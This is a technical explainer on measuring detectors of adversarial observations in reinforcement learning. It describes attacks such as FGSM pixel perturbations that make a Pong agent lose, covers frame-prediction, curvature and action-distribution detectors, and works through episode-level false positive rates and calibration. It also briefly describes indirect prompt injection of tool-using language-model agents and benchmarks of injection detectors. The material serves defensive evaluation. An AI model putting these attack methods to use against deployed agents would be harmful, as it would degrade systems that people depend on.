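# Evaluating detectors of adversarial observations: false positive rates, episode-level alarms and the cost of missed attacks

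## What a detector of adversarial observations does and how it is scored

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by reward. In each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. It then collects any reward that follows and receives the next observation. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. An episode is one complete run of the task, and its return is the sum of its rewards. In Pong, an Atari 2600 game that much of this research uses, an episode is a match to 21 points. The return is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it lies between −21 and 21.

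The agent never sees the state of the world directly. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes the true state $s_t$ at step $t$ from the observation $o_t$, which the policy uses to choose an action. An attack on observations alters $o_t$ before it reaches the agent and leaves $s_t$ unchanged. In Pong, for example, the attacker slightly changes the picture that the policy receives, but not the ball, the paddles or the score. If the policy then picks a worse action, that action affects the true state, and the next step starts from a worse position.

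Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, set out the usual threat model, which specifies what the attacker can do and knows. At each step the attacker may add a perturbation $\delta_t$ to the observation. The attacker knows the policy's parameters (a "white-box" attack) but does not know that a detector is running. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe a more realistic attacker, who cannot rewind the game or write to the agent's memory, must work at the speed of play, and must keep the perturbation small to avoid detection by a person or an anomaly detector. Attackers who tamper with rewards, actions or training are a separate problem. Here, an episode counts as attacked if the attacker altered at least one observation, and as clean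 otherwise.

### A simple attack on Pong

The first attack on trained Atari agents is still one of the easiest to follow. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, borrowed it from image classification, where it goes by the name of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the policy on the current observation $x$ and notes which action it favours. The attacker then computes the gradient of a cost $J$ that grows as the policy moves away from that action, and shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

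$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Each pixel barely moves, but all of them push against the favoured action at once.

Huang and colleagues scaled pixel brightness to run from 0 to 1, and in many cases a shift of $\epsilon = 0.001$ was enough to cut the agent's return by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image has brightness steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the altered frame as a normal picture file would round the shift away and leave the frame identical to the original.

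Somewhat larger changes can make a winning agent lose. Tekgul and Marchal tested a DQN agent (a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each possible action and takes the best) over ten games of Pong. Without an attack, its average return was 21, meaning that it won every game without conceding a point. Under FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the average was −21. A single perturbation, computed in advance and added to every frame, did the same damage. Random noise of similar size did little, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. An attacker also doesn't need to change the whole image or every frame. In the Atari game Breakout, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, degraded all four policies they tested by modifying 0.01% of the input, and they fooled the DQN agent by perturbing only 1% of frames.

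One defense against adversarial observations is to train agents to withstand them, which helps up to a point. A robustly trained Pong agent in Tekgul and Marchal's tests still won every game at $\epsilon = 0.01$, but at 0.02 its average return fell to between −14.6 and −21, depending on the attack. The literature review in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise lists work by Korkmaz in which state-of-the-art robust agents remained susceptible. A detector instead leaves the policy unchanged and raises an alarm, so that an operator or a fallback program can suspend the episode or override the action.

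### What detectors look at

Some detectors examine each observation on its own. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, nudge the observation $s$ by a small step $\eta$ along the gradient of the cost and compare the new cost with what a straight-line extrapolation would give:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s+\eta) - \left[\,J(s) + \nabla_s J(s)\cdot\eta\,\right]$$

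The remainder measures how the cost curves around $s$. The reasoning is that an attacker finds an adversarial frame by searching near a particular frame for a point where some wrong action has a low cost. This search tends to end where the cost no longer curves sharply downward. A clean frame doesn't come from such a search, so the cost is likely to curve downward more sharply around it. The detector records the mean and standard deviation of $\mathcal{L}$ over clean play and flags any observation whose $\mathcal{L}$ lies more than $t$ standard deviations from the mean. This takes one gradient and two runs of the policy per step, which is fast enough for live use.

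Other detectors compare the observation with a prediction of it. Lin and colleagues trained a network on a million frames per game to predict the next frame from the preceding frames and actions. The policy then runs on both the received frame and the predicted one, and the detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. The sum is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 2 when the two sets favor entirely different actions, with no overlap. If the policy gives "up" 90% and "down" 10% on the received frame and the reverse on the predicted frame, the sum is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The method assumes that the attacker targeted the policy and not the predictor, so the predictor can still produce a sensible frame from slightly perturbed earlier ones. It also needs an accurate predictor. In Pong, detection improved as prediction error fell. A more direct variant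 skips the policy and measures the distance between the predicted and observed states. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) includes a detector of this kind, but the benchmark tests for faults and drift and involves no attacker.

A detector can also monitor the agent's actions instead of its observations. Tekgul and Marchal's Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³) relies on the fact that after a given action, a trained agent is much more likely to take some actions than others. AD³ learns these frequencies from 12 clean episodes. During play, it builds the same table for the current episode and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the two. A sustained attack changes the agent's action patterns and raises the divergence. But the divergence is also high at the start of every episode,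 including clean ones, because the table doesn't yet have enough data to be stable. In Pong, AD³ therefore skips the first 400 steps.

### From a score to a verdict

All of these detectors produce a numerical score at each step. Mittag and colleagues write the scores for an episode of $T$ steps as $(z_0, z_1, \dots, z_{T-1})$, where a larger $z_t$ means stronger evidence that something is wrong. Scores from different detectors have no common unit, and a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of an attack. Mittag and colleagues warn against reading two common scores, reconstruction error and disagreement among several models, as calibrated probabilities.

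Someone has to pick a threshold, the value that a step's score must exceed to count towards an alarm. An alarm rule turns the step scores of an episode into one verdict, alarm or no alarm. The simplest rule raises the alarm as soon as any one score exceeds the threshold. AD³ uses a stricter rule, which raises the alarm only when a large share of the scores in a time window exceed the threshold.

A detector's errors can be counted by step or by episode, and the two counts can differ enormously, because a long clean episode has many steps at which a false alarm could occur. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, for example, report detection at a false positive rate of 1% of observations. The definitions below work for either unit, and the example uses episodes.

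### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An attacked episode is a true positive (TP) if the detector raises an alarm and a false negative (FN) if it doesn't. A clean episode is a false positive (FP) if the detector raises an alarm and a true negative (TN) if it doesn't. Suppose a test contains 1,000 clean and 100 attacked episodes, and the detector raises an alarm in 10 of the clean episodes and 60 of the attacked ones.

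| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked episodes | 60 (TP) | 40 (FN) | 100 |
| Clean episodes | 10 (FP) | 990 (TN) | 1,000 |

Four rates follow:

$$\text{False positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{10}{1000} = 1\%$$

$$\text{True positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{60}{100} = 60\%$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{60}{70} \approx 86\%$$

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{\text{all episodes}} = \frac{1050}{1100} \approx 95\%$$

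The true positive rate is also called the detection rate or recall. The false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate, here 40%. An alarm on an attacked episode counts as a true positive even if it comes too late to prevent the harm. The false positive rate uses only clean episodes and the true positive rate only attacked ones, so neither depends on how many of each the tester ran. Together, the two rates at the chosen threshold are the detector's operating point.

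Precision and accuracy depend on the mix of clean and attacked episodes, and precision falls steeply when attacks are rare. Published precision figures are therefore hard to apply to another setting. When AD³ guarded a DQN agent in Breakout against FGSM, Tekgul and Marchal measured a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1.0, meaning that it caught every attacked episode and about three alarms in ten were false. The false positive rate would be about 43% if there were equal numbers of clean and attacked episodes, but about 4% if there were ten clean episodes for every attacked one.

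A detector's score also depends on what counts as a positive. Lin and colleagues count a perturbed frame as a positive only if it changed the agent's action. They argue that including failed attempts can make a detector look unreasonably good.

A detector that never fires would have a false positive rate of 0% on the episodes in the table. It would label all 1,000 clean episodes correctly and all 100 attacked ones wrongly, for an accuracy of 1000/1100, or 91%. That is less than five points below the detector that caught 60 attacks. With 10 attacked episodes instead of 100, the detector that never fires would have an accuracy of 99%. In both cases its true positive rate would be zero, and its precision would be undefined because it raises no alarms.

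On clean episodes, accuracy equals 100% minus the false positive rate, so a silent detector, which never raises an alarm, scores 100%. Accuracy on clean episodes therefore means little by itself. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) reports it alongside the false negative rate under attack, which stayed below 0.04, compared with 1 for a silent detector.

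### The ROC curve and AUROC

The values in the table depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more clean episodes. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that the detector never fires, and ends at (1, 1), where the detector fires on everything. If the detector's scores carry no information, the curve follows the diagonal between these points. A good detector's curve rises steeply near the left edge because the detector catches most attacks at thresholds that flag few clean episodes.

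AUROC, the area under this curve, condenses it to one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. For $m$ attacked cases with scores $a_i$ and $n$ clean cases with scores $c_j$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[a_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = c_j]\right)$$

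If four clean episodes have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two attacked episodes have scores of 0.5 and 0.9, there are eight pairs of one attacked and one clean episode. The 0.9 is higher than all four clean scores and the 0.5 is higher than three, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Perfect separation gives 1. A detector that assigns every episode the same score gets 0.5, because each tie counts as half.

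The choice of clean cases to compare against can change the result. If a score naturally runs high early in an episode, as AD³'s does, comparing early attacked steps with late clean ones partly measures the difference in timing. Mittag and colleagues control for this with a "matched-time" AUROC, which compares the scores after a fault begins with clean scores from the same time steps.

AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors whose scores have different units. But a detector in use has a threshold, and AUROC does not describe its performance there. Suppose one clean episode in ten scores above every attacked episode, and the other nine score below every attacked episode. AUROC is then 0.9, which seems good, but any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags at least a tenth of clean episodes. An operator who accepts false alarms on only 1% of clean episodes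 will therefore catch no attacks.

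## From single steps to whole episodes

Some detectors, such as the frame-prediction detector of Lin and colleagues, classify each step separately, so their false positive rate is naturally measured as the share of clean steps they flag. But an operator who suspends the episode at the first alarm needs to know the share of clean episodes that contain an alarm, which can be hundreds of times larger when episodes are long.

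### How errors on single steps add up

Let $a$ be the false positive rate per step and $T$ the number of steps in an episode. The detector stays silent on one clean step with probability $1-a$. If errors at different steps are independent, it stays silent on two steps with probability $(1-a)^2$ and on the whole episode with probability $(1-a)^T$. When a single flagged step is enough to raise the alarm, the false positive rate per episode is therefore

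$$1-(1-a)^T$$

With a per-step false positive rate of $a$ = 0.1% and episodes of $T$ = 500 steps, this is $1-0.999^{500}$, so the detector would interrupt about 39% of clean episodes.

| False positive rate per step | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | about 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.002% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

To raise an alarm on no more than a share $e$ of clean episodes, a detector needs a per-step false positive rate of at most $a = 1-(1-e)^{1/T}$. Limiting alarms to 1% of clean 500-step episodes requires a rate of about 0.002%, or one false flag in 50,000 clean steps. The 1% false positive rate that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen allow is 500 times higher and, if errors are independent, would raise an alarm in 99% of these episodes.

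### Bounds for errors that cluster

Errors in a game are rarely independent. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if an unusual but harmless position pushes one score over the threshold, it will probably push the next few over too.

Clustering lowers the rate per episode, and a simple count shows by how much. If all episodes have the same length, a clean episode contains $Ta$ flagged steps on average, however the errors depend on one another. In the example, that is 0.5. If the episodes with an alarm contain $c$ flagged steps each on average, then

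$$\text{False positive rate per episode} = \frac{Ta}{c}$$

An episode with an alarm has at least one flagged step and at most $T$, so the rate lies between $a$ and $Ta$ (or 100%, if $Ta$ is larger than 1). In the example, the bounds are 0.1% and 50%. The rate reaches 50% if no episode has more than one flagged step, and falls to 0.1% if one episode in a thousand has all 500 steps flagged and the rest have none. Independent errors give 39%, close to the top of the range, because few episodes then have more than one flagged step. If false flags come in runs of ten, with at most one run per episode, the rate is 5%.

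The upper bound holds even when errors are not independent, so a step rate of 1%/500, or 0.002%, keeps the episode rate at or below 1%. But if the errors come in runs of ten, a step rate of 0.02% would be enough, and the stricter threshold loses detections unnecessarily. Counting alarms on clean episodes measures the episode rate directly, without guessing how errors cluster.

Published error rates for another kind of agent show both compounding and clustering. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language-model agent will read, such as a web page or a tool's output. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors of such instructions on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. It reports how many outputs each detector flagged and how many tasks those flags would have stopped. The last column below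 gives the number of independent outputs per task that would turn the per-output rate into the per-task rate under the compounding formula.

| Detector | Clean outputs flagged | Clean tasks stopped | Implied independent outputs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 3.3 |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.6 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.5 |

ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard flag almost the same share of outputs, but the share of tasks PIGuard would stop is nine percentage points lower, so its false flags must be concentrated in fewer tasks. The 95% intervals for the two task rates overlap (60–78% for ProtectAI v2 and 51–70% for PIGuard), so a new set of tasks might not reproduce the gap. Even with only a few outputs per task, each detector would stop most harmless tasks.

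### Four alarm rules on two attacks

A detector can raise the alarm at the first flagged step, wait for several high scores within a short window, average the scores over the episode, or keep a running sum of the evidence. The best rule depends on how the attack spreads over time.

Suppose that clean scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that episodes last 500 steps. A constant weak attack raises every score by 0.2. A brief attack raises five consecutive scores by 4 and leaves the other 495 alone. To make the comparison fair, each rule gets the threshold at which it raises an alarm on about 1% of clean episodes:

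- Any step: one score exceeds 4.1.
- Window: at least three of five consecutive scores exceed 2.16.
- Episode mean: the average of all 500 scores exceeds 0.104.
- Running sum: the sum $g_t$ exceeds 31, where $g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + z_t - 0.1)$ and $z_t$ is the score at step $t$.

The running sum adds each new score, subtracts a small allowance and never drops below zero, so it stays near zero under ordinary fluctuations and grows when scores rise persistently. This method, called CUSUM, has long been used as a formal test for change. The detection rates below are calculated from the assumptions, with approximations for the window and the running sum.

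| Alarm rule | Constant weak attack | Brief attack, 5 of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any step | 2% | 95% |
| Three of five steps | 4% | over 99% |
| Episode mean | 98% | 8% |
| Running sum | about 93% | about 30% |

The any-step rule is nearly useless against the weak attack. Its threshold is so high that raising every score by 0.2 only increases the chance of crossing it from 0.002% to 0.005% per step. The mean detects this attack because averaging 500 scores shrinks their random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22, which puts the attack's mean score more than four standard deviations above that of clean play. But the brief attack adds only 20 points to the total over 500 steps, which raises the mean by 0.04, less than one standard deviation.

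Under the weak attack, the running sum gains 0.1 per step on average and usually crosses its threshold after roughly 300 steps. The brief attack adds about 19.5 at once, which is less than the threshold of 31, so the alarm depends on the sum already being high or drifting higher afterwards. Mittag and colleagues likewise recommend the running sum for sustained changes and expect it to do less well on brief ones. But adding up scores doesn't help if the scores carry little information, and in their tests on a simulated lunar lander the running sum did poorly overall, with an average matched-time AUROC of 0.495 over nine kinds of fault.

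The window rule also depends on the attacked steps being close together. If the attacker spaces the same five changes 100 steps apart, the rule's detection rate drops from over 99% to about 3%, while the any-step rule and the mean do exactly as well as before. A rule with a wider window, which requires 277 of the 500 scores to be above zero, catches about 88% of weak attacks but under 2% of brief ones.

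An operator can use two rules together. If each raises an alarm on 0.5% of clean episodes, the pair does so on at most 1%. With the any-step rule and the episode mean both set this way, the pair catches at least 92% of the brief attacks and 97% of the weak ones, so covering both kinds lowers the detection rate for each by only a few percentage points. However, the episode mean can be computed only once the episode is over, which is too late to interrupt an attack but may be soon enough to protect the next episode.

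### Detectors that pool many steps

Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2023), in *Know Your Enemy*, measured how much a detector gains from looking at more than one step. They used a simulated football game in which one agent kicks and another defends the goal. Gleave and colleagues had earlier trained goalkeepers that win by moving in ways that confuse the kicker, such as contorting on the ground. These goalkeepers don't tamper with the kicker's observations, so the episodes are not attacked in the sense used here. But the detection problem is similar, because a classifier must use the kicker's observations or its network's activations to tell whether the opponent is adversarial.

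A random forest, the best of four standard classifiers, reached about 71% accuracy from a single timestep. An LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order and retains information from earlier steps, reached about 98% on whole episodes.

The 71% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because adversarial episodes are longer than normal ones. In the longer workshop version, *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours* (2023), they average 296 steps, compared with 184 for normal episodes. With equal numbers of episodes, about 62% of all steps come from adversarial ones. Unless the researchers balanced the steps before training, a classifier that labelled every step "adversarial" would be right 62% of the time.

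Combining weak evidence from many steps can classify an episode reliably. If a classifier were right on 71% of both clean and attacked steps, with independent errors, a majority vote over 35 steps would be right more than 99% of the time. Errors that persist through an episode would reduce this gain. The LSTM can also use the order of movements, which doesn't affect a majority vote.

A verdict on the finished episode comes too late for the kicker, so Caulfield Curley and colleagues also built a live version. After each step, the network outputs a number between 0 (adversarial) and 1 (normal), and the alarm rule averages the last 35 outputs. In the first version, an average below 0.05 means adversarial, one above 0.8 means normal, and anything between leaves the episode undecided. Raising the upper threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cut wrong verdicts from seven to one in 250 episodes, but it also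 cut correct verdicts reached by the 40% mark from 163 to 109.

They then ran the classifier inside the agent for 4,500 episodes against each type of opponent. Using observations, it detected 90.4% of adversarial opponents and raised no false alarms. It remained undecided about the other 9.6%, which count as missed attacks. Using activations, it detected 92.4% but raised a false alarm in 2.6% of normal episodes. Both detection rates are below the 98% accuracy on whole episodes. Even so, when the kicker responded to the observation classifier's alarms by ignoring the goalkeeper's movements, its average win rate rose from 55.3% to 72.1%.

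The classifier may partly detect strange behavior in general. When the researchers added a goalkeeper that moved at random, the activation-based version told random from adversarial play with only 68% accuracy.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, pool steps before computing the score. For each variable in the observation, such as a position or a speed, their detector takes the last ten values and computes two statistics. One is their mean, which picks up a change of level. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it:

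$$k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each earlier one, and $s$ and $\sigma$ are scaling constants. Sudden jumps make $d$ large and the similarity small. An isolation forest turns the two statistics into a score for each variable, giving high scores to points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The detector then averages these scores.

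On the cart-pole balancing task with light observation noise, the two statistics together reached an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.80 for the mean alone and 0.70 for the similarity alone. Training the detector took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for a rival that computes 794 statistics. A random process, not an attacker, generated the noise.

The abstract of *DEEDEE* describes the mean as "episode-wise", but the algorithm computes both statistics over a ten-step window and gives a score at each step. Aljaafari and colleagues set no alarm threshold and report no false positive rate per episode. That rate can't be derived from the AUROC either. Neighboring windows share nine of their ten observations, so false flags are likely to come in runs, and the length of those runs would strongly affect the rate.

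### Alarms before the attack begins

Attacks often start partway through an episode. If a tester counts every attacked episode with an alarm as a detection, an alarm at step 20 counts as detecting an attack that begins at step 166.

A blind detector, which flags steps at random, raises an alarm in the same share of clean and attacked episodes when both have the same length. If it flags 0.1% of steps and each episode has 500 steps, its true positive rate and false positive rate per episode are both 39%. A detection rate per episode is therefore uninformative without the false positive rate per episode.

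False alarms before an attack starts also inflate the measured detection rates of useful detectors. In the tests by Mittag and colleagues, every fault starts at step 166 of at most 500. If a detector had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, 15% of episodes would contain one before the fault started. A detector that responds to 60% of attacks after they start would then appear to detect 66%, because early false alarms would be counted as detections for 15% of the attacks it misses.

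Counting only alarms raised after the attack starts removes only part of the credit that the blind detector gets for chance alarms. It would still raise an alarm by chance in 28% of episodes during the remaining 334 steps. A fair comparison therefore needs the share of clean episodes with an alarm during the same 334 steps. The tester should report earlier alarms separately as false alarms, since an operator who stopped the episode at step 20 would have found nothing wrong.

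A related error, which the matched-time AUROC avoids, is to compare late steps with early ones from the same episodes. Mittag and colleagues measured its effect by treating the later part of clean episodes as if it contained a fault. A detector whose scores don't depend on time should get an AUROC of about 0.5 in this test. One of theirs, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, got 0.812 because its scores rise as an episode goes on. In tests with faults, its AUROC was 0.901 when they compared steps before and after the fault but only 0.539 with matched times, so almost all of its apparent ability to detect faults came from this rise.

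*DEEDEE*'s labelling is vulnerable because it marks steps as normal before the anomaly starts and abnormal from then on. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports the same weakness in the standard evaluation of detectors that read a language model's activations to find hidden instructions. That evaluation takes its harmless examples from other moments of attacked runs, so a detector can learn the position or length of the text instead of the injection.

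### Attacked episodes that run longer or shorter

An attack can change how long an episode lasts. An attacked lander may crash early, while an attacked kicker may take longer to finish. Either change affects the number of chances for a false flag, even if the detector cannot detect the attack.

In the football experiment, Caulfield Curley and colleagues report a median length of 272.5 steps for adversarial episodes and 171.5 for normal ones. A blind detector that flags 0.1% of steps at random would raise an alarm in 24% of episodes of the adversarial length and 16% of episodes of the normal length. It would appear to detect attacks even though its step scores contain no information. If attacks shortened episodes instead, the same detector would look worse than chance.

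Episode length may also have helped the LSTM. The researchers padded every episode to 500 steps and had the network skip the padding, but it still processed more real steps in longer episodes. Length is unlikely to explain most of its success, because in the live test based on activations, correct verdicts on adversarial opponents came after 36% of the episode on average, before the episode's final length was known.

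A tester can check whether episode length is skewing the comparison by measuring how well length alone separates clean from attacked episodes. If it separates them well, the tester should compare alarm rates over the same number of steps, for example the first 150 steps of every episode that lasts that long. Leaving out shorter episodes creates another bias if the strongest attacks end the game quickly, so the tester should also report how many were left out.

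### Point-adjust, or how random alarms win benchmarks

Research on anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings from a water plant, has long used a generous scoring convention called point-adjust. If a detector flags any step in an anomalous stretch, the tester counts every step in that stretch as correctly flagged. Xu and colleagues introduced the convention in 2018 on the grounds that one alert during a fault may be enough for someone to act.

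Point-adjust can change the results a lot. The usual measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives a short example in which point-adjust raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change in the detector.

The compounding formula shows why random flagging scores so well under point-adjust. Suppose that anomalies make up 5% of all steps and come in stretches of 500, and that a detector flags 1% of steps at random. The probability that it flags at least one step in a given stretch is $1-0.99^{500}$, or 99%. Point-adjust then counts nearly all the anomalous steps as detected, while only 1% of the normal steps count as false positives. The detector's F1 is 0.91, but would be below 0.02 without the adjustment.

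In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) compared random scores with seven published methods on five widely used datasets, using the best threshold for each.

| Dataset | Random scores, adjusted F1 | Best of seven methods, adjusted F1 | Random scores, unadjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 |
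| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 |

With point-adjust, random scores beat all seven methods on four of the five datasets. The exception is SMD, whose anomalous stretches average only 90 steps, so a random flag is less likely to land in one. Without the adjustment, random scores do about as well as flagging every step.

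Like point-adjust, an alarm rule for whole episodes lets one flagged step decide the verdict on hundreds. This is fair as long as the same rule applies to clean episodes, because the false positive rate then compounds over steps just as the detection rate does. Point-adjust merges the anomalous steps into one event but still counts normal steps one by one. Reporting detections per episode next to false positives per step would repeat this mistake for adversarial observations. In 500-step episodes attacked from the start, a detector that flags each step at random with 1% probability would appear to catch 99% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

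Several replacements reduce the credit a detector gets for a lucky hit. Kim and colleagues propose applying the adjustment only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage, K, of the stretch. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another variant that counts only alarms in the first $k$ steps of the anomaly. If $k$ is 10, the chance that the blind detector in the example gets credit falls from 99% to about 10%.

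*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the replacements on 250 time series, each with a single anomalous stretch. One set of random scores rarely came close to the best real detector under any of them. With the best of 41 random sets, Kim and colleagues' version held up fairly well, with random scores reaching 90% of the best real detector's result on 7% to 14% of the series, depending on K. For AUROC computed over steps, however, that share rose from 4% with one set to 60% with the best of 41. An anomalous stretch may contain hundreds of steps, but for this purpose it behaves much like a single case, and the AUROC of random scores varies widely when there is only one case to rank.

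## Setting the alarm threshold on clean episodes

A tester can usually record plenty of clean play but can't know which attacks will come. Most testers therefore use only clean episodes to set the threshold, choosing a level that few of those episodes cross. These calibration episodes should not be used for anything else. If the detector also learned normal play from them, it would probably score them lower than new clean episodes, and the threshold would be too low.

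### Pooled steps or episode peaks

A common method pools the step scores of all calibration episodes and takes a high percentile as the alarm threshold. With 24 clean episodes of 500 steps, there are 12,000 scores, and 120 of them lie above the 99th percentile. The percentile fixes the number of flagged steps but not the number of episodes that contain them. Suppose the detector interrupts an episode at the first flagged step. If all 120 flagged steps come from one episode, it interrupts one clean episode in 24, or about 4%. If each episode contains five, it interrupts all 24.

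Even a very strict percentile threshold can produce frequent false alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which describes an anomaly detector for time series, sets the threshold so that about one normal window in a thousand exceeds it. With a new window every ten seconds, that means a false alarm roughly every three hours.

The alternative is to keep only the highest score of each episode, its peak, and take a quantile of the peaks. An episode contains a score above the threshold exactly when its peak is above it, so the share of such peaks is the false positive rate per episode on the calibration data, however the errors cluster. To allow an alarm in two of the 24 episodes, the tester sets the threshold at the third-highest peak.

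This also works for stricter alarm rules, as long as they have a threshold. For each clean episode, the tester finds the lowest threshold that raises no alarm, then sets the alarm threshold to a quantile of these values. If an alarm requires three high scores in a window of five, the tester takes the third-highest score in each window, and the episode's value is the largest of these. If the rule uses a running sum, the episode's value is the highest the sum reaches. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) calibrates a running sum this way to detect robot failures. Because each episode contributes one number, episodes of different lengths need no padding or trimming.

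### The conformal rule

The false alarm rate on the calibration episodes only estimates the rate on new ones. Conformal prediction turns this estimate into a bound without assuming any particular distribution of scores, and requires only that the $n$ calibration episodes and the new clean episode be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs of the same agent in the same environment meet this condition, even though the steps within each run are correlated.

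If the episodes are exchangeable, the new peak is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ peaks. With 24 calibration episodes, the new peak has a 1/25 chance of being the highest. A threshold at the highest calibration peak therefore gives a new clean episode at most a 4% chance of crossing it. Ties can only lower this chance, as long as a score must exceed the threshold to count as a crossing.

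More generally, if the threshold is the $k$-th smallest calibration peak, then

$$P(\text{new clean peak exceeds the threshold}) \le 1-\frac{k}{n+1}$$

To keep this probability at or below $\alpha$, the tester chooses

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

If the formula gives $k = n+1$, there are too few calibration episodes, and the only threshold that satisfies the bound is one that no score can cross. The smallest usable $n$ is $1/\alpha - 1$, rounded up. However long the episodes are, a 10% bound needs at least 9 of them, a 5% bound 19, a 1% bound 99 and a 0.1% bound 999.

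With 50 calibration episodes and a target false alarm rate of 10%, *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* sets the threshold at the 46th-smallest peak, which bounds the rate at 5/51, or 9.8%. The ordinary 90th percentile would be the 45th-smallest peak, with a bound of 6/51, or 11.8%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the ordinary percentile of the peaks. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also omits the finite-sample correction and describes its error level as approximate. The correction matters more with fewer episodes. The ordinary 99th percentile of 24 peaks is at or just below the highest one, so a new clean episode has about a 4% chance of crossing it, four times the 1% target.

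The bound is also an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. A particular set may contain only unusually calm episodes, which would make its threshold too low. When the threshold is the highest of $n$ peaks, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds $r$ is at most $(1-r)^n$, because all $n$ calibration peaks would have to fall below the top share $r$ of clean-episode peaks. With 24 episodes, the chance that the true rate is above 4% could be as high as 38%, and the chance that it is above 10% could be as high as 8%. With 99 episodes, the chance that it is above 3% is at most about 5%.

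Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, aim for a stronger guarantee. They monitor robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into actions, and look for thresholds that, with a chosen high probability, both keep the false positive rate per episode within a set limit and detect at least a set share of failures before they happen. The detection condition requires examples of failed episodes. An attack detector would likewise need attacked episodes for calibration, and the guarantee would cover only attacks drawn from the same mix as those episodes.

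### When clean play changes

Conformal calibration on clean episodes bounds the false alarm rate, but it does not guarantee that the detector will catch anything, since a detector that never raises an alarm also satisfies the bound. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) bounds the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful robot run but explicitly claims no guarantee of detecting failures. The bound also does not rule out frequent false alarms on successful runs in unfamiliar conditions.

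Calibrating only on successful runs makes sense for a failure detector but would be a mistake for an attack detector. An agent sometimes loses without any interference. If the calibration episodes include only its wins, an ordinary loss may raise the alarm, and the bound on the false positive rate won't cover it.

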